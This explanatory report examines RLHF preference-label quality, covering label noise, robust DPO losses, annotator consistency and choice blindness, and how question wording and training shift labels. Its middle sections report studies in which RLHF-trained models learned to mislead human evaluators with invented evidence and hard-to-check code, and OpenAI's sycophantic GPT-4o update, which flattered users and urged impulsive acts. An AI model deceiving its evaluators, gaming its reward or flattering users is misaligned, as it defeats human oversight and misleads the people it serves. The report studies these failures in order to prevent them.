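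The reward models were also small. Wu notes that developers typically use reward models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which may be less affected by noise or may learn subtler cues. Best-of-N only selects among existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and gives it more chances to exploit mistakes in the reward.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, later trained policies on flipped labels. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry equation to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI system, and used a reward model to judge its answers against those of a policy trained on the original labels. The policy trained on flipped labels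 won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of its labels were flipped, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%, where 50% would mean the flips did no harm.

So random errors can make a policy noticeably worse at rates that barely change a reward model's accuracy. The two sets of results come from different models and data, and no person judged the final answers. Still, they suggest that developers should test the policy before assuming it tolerates noise as well as the reward model's ranking accuracy does.

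### What noise-robust losses assume

Since random errors do some harm, researchers have designed training losses that correct for them. Robust DPO is a simple example. Let ε be the probability that a label is flipped, and let L(A over B) be the ordinary penalty when the label favours A. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, robust DPO replaces this penalty with

[(1 − ε) · L(A over B) − ε · L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

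If 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected loss is 0.8 times the penalty for the recorded order, minus 0.2 times the penalty for the reverse order, all divided by 0.6. Averaged over many pairs, the effects of the flipped labels cancel, leaving the penalty that clean labels would have given. If half the labels are flipped (ε = 0.5), the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

This works if every label has the same chance of being wrong and the developers know that chance. Errors driven by a cue, such as length, break the first condition. Suppose careful judges would choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time, whatever its length. Suppose also that hurried annotators flip 5% of labels when the more accurate answer is longer and 35% when it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, the average flip rate is 20%.

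The hurried annotators choose the accurate answer 77% of the time when it is longer and 59% when it is shorter. Correcting both figures for a flip rate of 20% gives 95% and 65%, but the right figure is 80% in both cases. The correction strengthens the preference for accuracy but also widens the gap between long and short answers from 18 points to 30.

Luo and colleagues found something similar in simulations where they knew the true preference. In one version, the label flips depended on a feature unrelated to that preference. Robust DPO reduced the overall error from 0.67 to 0.56 and made the learned preference about the right strength, but the relative weights it gave to different features were as wrong as before. The angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.592 for robust DPO, 0.591 for plain DPO and 0.153 for a model given the correct labels.

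Systematic error can also come from sources other than cues. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that an annotator's state while judging can push labels in one direction on certain prompts, and that people who work in the same conditions may share the bias.

Other methods try to identify which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues' method lowers a label's weight when the model strongly disagrees with it, and can reverse the label. With 10 to 30% of labels randomly flipped, its policies won 53 to 55% of comparisons against plain DPO trained on the original labels. Finding the flipped labels can't explain all of this advantage, because the method also won 52.8% of comparisons when the researchers had flipped none. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of its flags were right.

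When an irrelevant feature drove the flips, the method improved the angle only slightly, to 0.566. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, and its mathematical guarantees hold only if that fit points in roughly the right direction. If the model has already learned to favor long answers, its predictions will conflict with labels from annotators who correctly chose a short one, and the method would then weaken some of the best labels in the dataset.

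Any algorithm is also limited in what it can infer from a single label. Suppose we know the true difference d between two answers' scores, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely. Luo and colleagues show that the best possible guess about whether a given label was flipped is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)). That is 50% for a tie, 12% for a difference of two points and 3% for a difference of three and a half. Algorithms are therefore least able to find errors in close pairs, which did the most damage in Wu's experiment.

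Some methods allow the chance of an error to depend on features such as length. FA-DPO, described by Luo and colleagues, uses a pair's features to estimate the probability that its label is flipped, but it recovers the true preference only if its model of the errors is right. For length, designers would have to know how much annotators overvalue it. They can't easily learn this from the labels alone, because annotators who overvalue length can make the same choices as annotators who correctly find the longer answers better.

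Correcting for label noise can do worse than no correction if the method is poorly matched to the noise. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, flipped labels in HH-RLHF according to length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. When they flipped 20% or more, Dr. DPO, a loss designed to guard against worst-case noise, ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO. Their own method held up better. It gives less weight to pairs whose ranking weakens sharply after a small change to the policy, and does not model label errors.

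This is encouraging, though the bias was artificial and the researchers tested the models on labels without it. A developer whose annotators all favour a cue would usually test on labels from the same annotators. A reward model that had learned the cue would look more accurate on those labels than one that had not.

### More convincing answers that are still wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what a policy does when people overlook real errors, which artificially flipped labels can't show. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a long story, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem, and a set of tests checks whether the program works.

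The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For each task, people judged 250 outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each QuALITY answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

The training reward came from sources other than these evaluators. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on judgments of answers and arguments that people made without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). For APPS, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the checks evaluators made in a pilot study.

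| Task and source of the reward | Time limit | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, untimed human judgements | 3 minutes | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it failed don't affect them. Evaluators put in at least as much effort when judging the trained model. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

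The outputs had become harder to check. On QuALITY, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and was less likely to contradict itself halfway through an argument. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed the full set. When the team instead used actual correctness as the reward, correctness rose and the wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

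In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never received the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy received less than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 86 to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the question.

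The researchers reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original pattern.

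Chandna and colleagues reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the wrong answers in their version became more convincing. Their criticism of the programming task is weaker because they didn't retrain the model for that task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long text. On that reading, the QuALITY experiment is about a partial view, a display that omits facts on which the target property depends. The reward came from a judge that couldn't see whether an answer was true, and the policy learned to sound right. Restoring the story, along with the other changes, allowed the policy to learn the right answers. This is useful to designers whose annotators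 can't check the facts, but it doesn't show how often RLHF misleads people when the evidence is available.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

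OpenAI first attributed GPT‑4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said can favour agreeable responses.

But the ratings were only one of several changes in the update, which also altered, among other things, how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, what ChatGPT remembered about a user also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened generally. OpenAI published no experiment that separates these effects, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy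 came from the ratings.

These ratings also differ from the labels in the other studies because a user rates a single answer, has no instructions from the designers and may sincerely enjoy being agreed with. Some of the thumbs-up ratings therefore accurately recorded what people liked, and the mistake was to treat them as evidence of what was good for those people. Others may have come from users who would have objected if they had seen how readily the model agreed with everyone else.

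OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they used the same kind of evidence. A trial with a small number of users gave good results on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

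## How can designers check that labels capture the intended property?

Like OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update, checks on preference labels can fail if they rely on the same kind of evidence as the labels. Suppose designers want accurate answers but worry that annotators are choosing long ones. A check can detect this only if annotators who judge by length would get a different result from those who judge by accuracy. Several common checks don't meet this condition, although they are useful for finding other problems.

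| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Random errors, unclear instructions, different values | A cue that all the annotators share |
| Repeated items | Guessing, and judgements that change from day to day | Any rule that the annotator applies steadily |
| Reworded items | Judgements that depend on phrasing | A misreading that survives the rewording |
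| Swapped order | A habit of choosing by position on the screen | Cues inside the answers, such as length |
| Items with known answers | Inattention, and blindness to errors like those in the test | Failures on harder items |
| Experts with more time and tools | Errors that come from haste, ignorance or a partial view | Errors that the experts make too |
| Pairs that differ only in the target property | Whether annotators can see the property | Whether they use it when a cue points the other way |

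### Agreement, repetition and order

Designers can measure agreement only if at least two people judge the same pair, which some widely used datasets don't allow. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) list one annotator per prompt for both HH-RLHF and PRISM in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Community Alignment, the dataset they collected at Meta, has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Low agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether annotators are guessing, reading the instructions differently or applying different values. Even when agreement is high, annotators may all be relying on the same cue instead of judging the intended property.

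Designers can repeat items to check whether an annotator gives the same answer twice. This doesn't show whether she is judging the intended property, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer will also repeat every choice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to spot someone who is guessing, but not to rank annotators precisely. If a person repeats 16 of 20 choices, her true consistency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

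The order of the answers can affect people's choices without their knowing it. Wu recalls a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Designers can check for this bias by swapping the answers in half of the repeated items. Someone who always chooses the left-hand answer will seem consistent on the unswapped repeats but reverse every choice on the swapped ones. Swapping won't detect people who choose by length, because they will pick the same answer in either order.

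Designers can also reword an item without changing its meaning and compare the answers. For example, they could replace "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a fair test, because completeness is an extra criterion that could legitimately change the answer.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

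Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, where the same person had sometimes rated identical or similar material more than once. They used a program to score how similar the prompts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical, and kept pairs that scored above 0.9 in PRISM and above 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

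These rates depend heavily on how the researchers matched the prompts and how large a gap in ratings they counted as inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that four of the seven deserved different ratings. For example, one of two prompts about children tormenting a cat asked for much more graphic detail. An annotator who rated it 20 points higher for that reason would count towards the 35.7%. A second analysis allowed for such differences. It counted ratings as strongly inconsistent if they differed by more than 30 points on equivalent prompts, or by more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the others, and found 78 such cases out of 673 (11.6%).

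The best evidence comes from the three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. The two reactor prompts also had different average ratings, 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's average, and adding more annotators would not have removed the effect. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app produced nearly as many large gaps, but the differences cancelled out as random errors do, leaving averages of 48 and 49.

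A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. An annotator could argue that one reactor prompt describes a more reckless act than the other. The questions in the third pair are equally harmless but different, since one is about which degrees are common among a bank's executives and the other is about where its chief executive studied.

The PRISM figure has a similar weakness. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, so in more than half of the pairs the annotator may have given different scores because the answers differed. A wider search in the paper's appendix found that 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, and the rate was almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. This would make sense if most of the pairs matched different models' answers to the same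 prompt, which often deserve different scores. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, but this is weak evidence that people's judgements are unstable, because it is close to the rate in the wider search and far from 19.9%.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average even though the prompt, reply and model were the same. The researchers attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes, which are ratings from people with no real opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like carelessness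 or confusion, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

These explanations are the researchers' interpretations. The researchers report that every inconsistent rating of a greeting was a non-attitude, but they had used the type of content to decide which ratings were non-attitudes. They also selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

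### Harm verdicts that changed after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that filtering annotators reversed 18.6% of majority harm verdicts in PluriHarms, used a different measure that involves no repeated items. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected among random prompts rated by the same person. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

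Dividing by each person's overall variation partly corrects for annotators who rate everything near 100. But filtering by this ratio could remove some of the more careful annotators, because close reading can raise it. Someone who gives 60 to a mild description of cruelty and 95 to a graphic one gets a higher ratio than someone with the same overall variation who gives 80 to both.

To see how filtering affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority view on whether a prompt scored above 50. The appendix reports that verdicts changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The paper also does not report how many verdicts would change after leaving out a random half, so we can't tell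 how much of the change is due to inconsistency.

The researchers argue that better noise models wouldn't be enough, because a meaningless rating and one that depends on context need different treatment. They add that inconsistent annotators leaned towards lenient ratings instead of scattering evenly, but this supports their argument only if the ratio really measures inconsistency. They reject inattention as the explanation because, they say, inconsistencies vary with wording and content and persist among people who pass attention checks, although they give no separate figures for those people. They also found that age, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences between annotators, so designers couldn't use those traits to screen people in advance.

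On cost, the researchers say that even a small set of repeated items helps, and that nobody yet knows the minimum needed. They also point out that systematic errors may not average out, so current methods may not work as well as some people believe. They concede that larger studies must establish how common these problems are and whether they harm trained models.

Consistency checks miss annotators who consistently judge the wrong thing. Designers can look for these annotators by testing whether groups respond differently to particular items, and by interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

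### What written explanations can show

Some projects ask annotators for written reasons, which is cheaper than interviewing them. Annotators for Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices, and Zhang and colleagues report that people audited these explanations. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. One such experiment, by Wu, suggests that a sensible explanation is only weak evidence of a sound judgement.

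Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained ten of their choices on a separate page. For four of the ten, the page showed the answer that the participant had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Eleven people made all 18 objections.

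The experiment tested whether participants would notice when someone attributed the opposite choice to them. It did not test whether their original choices were good, so the result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

The explanations are more relevant to quality checks. In 21% of the swapped cases, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate" information. In another 34.5% the reasons fitted the original choice, and in 35.5% they were too vague to fit either. Explanations from people who missed the swap were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

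An auditor who reads annotators' explanations for their labels can reject empty or irrelevant ones, but can't assume that a plausible reason led to the choice. Reasons are more useful when the auditor can check them against the facts, which is possible for "The second answer gives ten times the usual dose" but not for "Good response, I like it." The auditor can check the claim about the dose no matter who wrote it or when they thought of it.

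The experiment probably exaggerates how often annotators would miss a swap in ordinary work, because participants couldn't see both answers when they wrote their explanations and had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Many of the pairs may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56% of the time. More people would presumably have noticed the swap if both answers had stayed on the screen with the chosen one marked. Nine participants noticed it but didn't object during the task, and described it only in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models classified the explanations, and Wu notes that more human checking would strengthen the results.

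### Bias from shared working conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that people under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of labels come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for comforting answers rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels from the same people won't remove or reveal this bias.

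The paper proposes auditing the labels for drift. Designers would check whether annotators' choices change as a session goes on, after a run of sensitive prompts, or when the company changes its instructions. They would need to know when each judgement was made and, preferably, by whom, and to rule out changes in the prompts and models as the cause.

So far this is a hypothesis and a plan, with no results. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. The audit would also miss a bias that stayed constant from the first day. If it did find drift, designers would need another check to tell whether the earlier or the later labels were better.

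### Known answers and better-equipped experts

Designers need some items with known correct answers to check whether annotators are right. Many projects include easy ones to catch people who aren't reading, but passing them is weak evidence that someone can make harder judgements. The crowd workers in Hosking's study marked down an answer written for a different request in over 97% of cases, yet they overlooked many factual errors. For a hard-to-see property, the test items need errors as well hidden as those in the real data.

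Designers can check labels by asking experts to judge a sample of the pairs that annotators have labelled. The experts need something the annotators lacked, such as an hour per pair, a search engine, the full document or the log of a software test, because experts who see only the annotators' screen may make the same mistakes. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites agreement of about 63% between annotators and researchers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This figure shows that the two groups judge differently, but not which group is right or whether they disagree about facts or values.

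High agreement with experts can mislead as well. Suppose experts verify 200 pairs and find that the longer answer is accurate in 160 and the shorter answer in the other 40. Annotators who always choose the longer answer will agree with the experts 80% of the time without checking any facts. Designers can detect this by scoring the 40 pairs separately, because these annotators will get all of them wrong. But if a cue such as length nearly always coincides with the target property, a random sample may contain too few of these pairs to show whether annotators are relying on the cue.

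### Pairs that differ only in the target property

Designers can solve this problem by making the pairs themselves. They take an accurate answer and change one fact, leaving the length, tone and layout alone. For example, one version recommends 50 milligrams of a medicine and the other 500. Annotators then judge the two versions in the usual way, without knowing it is a test. If they can't see the difference in accuracy, they will be right about half the time, because the versions don't differ in any other way.

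Suppose annotators pick the better output in 110 of 200 such pairs, or 55%. If they were guessing, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The result is about 1.4 standard errors above chance, and guessing would produce a score at least this high about 9% of the time. This doesn't settle whether the annotators can see the property, because their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 62%.

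A true accuracy of 55% would still be poor. If annotators notice the error in a share s of the pairs and guess on the rest, they are right in s + (1 − s)/2 of the pairs. This equals 55% when s is 10%, so they would be missing nine errors out of ten. Designers would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% accuracy from guessing.

These calculations assume that the judgements are independent. If ten annotators judge 20 pairs each, some will do better than others, which makes the results less certain. A standard correction, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies to annotators who share working conditions, divides the number of judgements by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of judgements in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the 200 judgements are equivalent to 69 independent ones, and a score of 55% is 0.8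 standard errors above chance.

Designers can give the same pairs to experts who can look things up. If the experts choose the accurate version 95% of the time and annotators choose it 55% of the time, the annotators probably lack time, knowledge or a full view. If the experts are also close to 50%, the change may not have made the answer worse.

A high score on pairs that differ only in the property shows that annotators can detect it, but not that they use it in ordinary work. When two answers differ only in a dose, for example, annotators may look harder than they normally would. Designers can test this by adding pairs in which the false answer is also longer or more confident. If annotators are right on 85% of the plain pairs and 60% of the new ones, the added length or confidence is leading them to choose false answers they could otherwise detect.

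Ordinary preference data may contain few pairs of answers that differ in the intended property. Zhang and colleagues showed how this affects training. They had GPT-4o choose whichever answer better expressed a given set of values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of answers barely moved towards those values, and beat the original model in only about half of comparisons. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers, all written by a single model, won roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also graded the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from a dataset but doesn't test whether people can see the property.

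Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Someone who changes a single number may leave the rest of the answer inconsistent with it, whereas the trained models in Wen's study supported their wrong answers with invented evidence. A more realistic test starts with a real mistake and has an expert correct it with as few changes as possible. The lightly edited summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used don't provide such a test, because the edits could improve anything about a summary and some changed its length. Designers would need separate pairs of wrong and corrected answers for each kind of error they care about, because annotators who can spot a wrong dose may still miss an invented citation.

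## How do the question, the answer format and annotator training change the labels?

When a check shows that labels don't measure the target property, the easiest things to change are the question, the answer format and annotator training. These changes don't show annotators any new evidence, so they can't help someone who has only a partial view. They can help when annotators see everything they need but answer a different question from the one assumed in training the reward model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this in a simple driving game, where they could calculate which choice each way of judging would produce.

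### Two ways to judge the same clip

In the game, a van drives around a grid. Each move loses a point, each coin earns a point, and reaching a goal earns 50 points and ends the game. Annotators see two short clips and pick one. They could judge by partial return, the number of points the van scores during the clip, or by regret, the number of points it misses out on by not making the best possible moves.

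Suppose the van starts four moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 46. In clip A it drives three squares away from the goal and picks up a coin on the third. In clip B it drives three squares towards the goal. Clip A scores −2 and clip B scores −3, so A is better by partial return. But the van in A is seven moves from the goal and can finish with at most −2 + 50 − 7 = 41 points, while the van in B can still finish with −3 + 50 − 1 = 46. Clip A has a regret of 5 and clip B a regret of 0, so B is better by regret.

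In symbols, let R be the partial return of a clip and V(s) the best score the van can still earn from position s. When every move has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

The Bradley-Terry equation can use either quantity. With partial return, it predicts that people choose clip A 73% of the time. With regret, it predicts that they choose clip B 99% of the time. An annotator who picks B because the van is heading for the goal has judged sensibly. But a reward model that assumes partial return attributes that choice to rewards within the clips, and may learn that collecting coins lowers the score.

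Most RLHF research assumes that people choose by partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which regret predicted people's choices better. They also point out that the difference mostly disappears in chatbot training, where a label usually covers one complete answer and nothing follows it. The difference matters more for systems that work in many steps. Suppose one clip shows a programming agent writing a quick patch and another shows it reading the code first. The second agent may be closer to a working fix, even though the first has produced more so far.

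### Five experiments

The researchers taught every participant the point values and let them play the game before they judged any clips. The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule that each change was meant to encourage. The last column compares how often the reward models trained on the two sets of labels led to near-optimal play, which the researchers judged from graphs.

| What the researchers changed | Target rule | People (changed / control) | Match, control | Match, changed | Learned reward |
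|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the statistic | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed the statistic | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Trained annotators | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Trained annotators | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Trained annotators, then switched game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
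| Trained annotators, then switched game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Reworded the question, game with luck | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Reworded the question, game with luck | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

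### Putting the number on the screen

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret and a third saw only the clips. All three answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers. Showing partial return still raised the share of labels that agreed with it by 27 percentage points, and showing regret raised agreement with regret by 20 points.

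The groups judged different mixes of clips. One van finished early, by reaching the goal or hitting a sheep (which costs 50 points), in 46% of the partial-return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, but in only 21% of the control group's. Such pairs may be easier to judge, which could account for part of the gain.

Designers could not use this display in practice, because calculating either number requires the true reward, and designers who knew the true reward would not need labels to learn it. The experiment does show that displaying a number can change people's choices a great deal without any instruction to follow it, although a quarter of choices still went against the displayed statistic. It also gives a rough idea of how much a reward model could improve if annotators judged by the rule assumed in training it. But it doesn't show that people understood the clips better. They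 may simply have picked the better number, in which case they would have followed a wrong number just as readily.

A robotics study suggests that people don't always defer to such a number. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's cumulative return (the total reward the robot had earned) above the animation, as a tiebreaker for ambiguous pairs. In the ambiguous pairs the paper describes, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. The researchers explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

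Cao and colleagues give no counts and had no group that worked without the number, so their study can't show how much the number influenced people. The two studies gave people different reasons to trust the number. In the driving game, participants had learned that points were the purpose of the game, and the comprehension test gave full marks for answering that the goal was "to maximize profit". Volunteers in the robot study could use their own idea of how a robot should open a window. When they overruled the number, they were right if the designers wanted natural movement, which the formula behind the number left out, but wrong if the designers wanted only what the formula measured.

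### Training annotators to follow a rule

In the second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the numbers and taught people to judge by one of the rules. Participants learned to calculate the rule's statistic and practised on three clips with feedback. They then compared six pairs without guidance, saw a worked example, and compared two more sets of six with feedback on each choice. Before the last set, the researchers told them how not to choose; the partial-return group, for example, was told to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later. Each person then labelled 50 pairs. All three groups of ten labelled the same 500 pairs, which avoided the first experiment's uneven mix of pairs.

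Matches with partial return rose from 54% to 76%, and matches with regret from 69% to 75%. But the trained groups also answered a question that named their rule, such as which path had "the highest score so far", while the control group was asked which path it preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

The paper's significance tests also treat each pair as an independent observation, although each person judged 50 of them. If choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the roughly 490 choices per group are equivalent to only about 83 independent ones. On this rough calculation, the gain for partial return is still three standard errors, but the gain for regret is less than one.

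Exclusions complicate the comparison further. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on the comprehension test or who ever preferred a clip that ended with hitting a sheep over one that didn't. This removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may have helped people understand the game. If so, the experiment compared nearly everyone who had that training with the better-performing half of those who hadn't, and probably understated its benefit.

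### Good labels that taught a poor reward

The group trained on partial return followed that rule well, but reward models that assumed partial return learned comparatively little from the group's labels. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the choice of clips.

Partial return adds up the points in a clip, and most clips had three moves. Adding two points to the value of every move in a reward model adds six points to both clips in a three-move pair, so the model predicts exactly the same choices. We therefore can't tell from these labels whether a move loses or earns one point. The policy depends heavily on this, because the van should hurry to the goal if moves lose points but drive around forever if they earn points, since reaching the goal ends the game.

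Pairs in which one clip ends early can settle the question, because the clips then differ in their number of moves. Only 72 of the 500 pairs were like this, because the researchers had mostly sampled the van's moves at random to imitate ordinary data collection. They also tried adding 50 pairs in which one van reached the goal early, labelled by a program with access to the true reward. With these pairs, the reward models led to near-optimal play more often at every dataset size they tried.

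However, reward models that assumed partial return did well when they learned from the group trained on regret. The researchers suggest a mathematical explanation, which they have not yet tested. A reward model that wrongly assumes partial return for these labels learns how good each move is compared with the best available one, and a policy can follow that directly. If this explanation is right, labels that fit the reward model's assumption more closely don't always produce a better policy. The paper concludes that all the training improved the learned reward, but its results for partial return are an exception.

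### Moving to a new game

In real projects, designers don't know the true reward, so they can't use it to give annotators feedback while training them on the task itself. They would have to teach the rule on an example task and hope that people apply it elsewhere. In the third experiment, people learned a rule in the driving game and then judged clips of a spaceship in a game with different point values.

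Training on partial return carried over, and matches rose from 60% to 86%. Training on regret made no difference (73% in both groups). The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2, where 1 is very easy) and rated its ability to work out the statistic lower (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is still near the easy end, so fatigue probably doesn't fully explain the result, and difficulty with the arithmetic seems more plausible. The researchers also note that the control group already matched regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

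The reward model trained on the regret group's labels nevertheless did better than the one trained on the control group's. The labels matched the regret rule no better than before, so conformity to regret can't explain the difference. With ten people in each group, it could be chance.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes much less work than training people. In the fourth experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which corresponds to partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which corresponds to regret.

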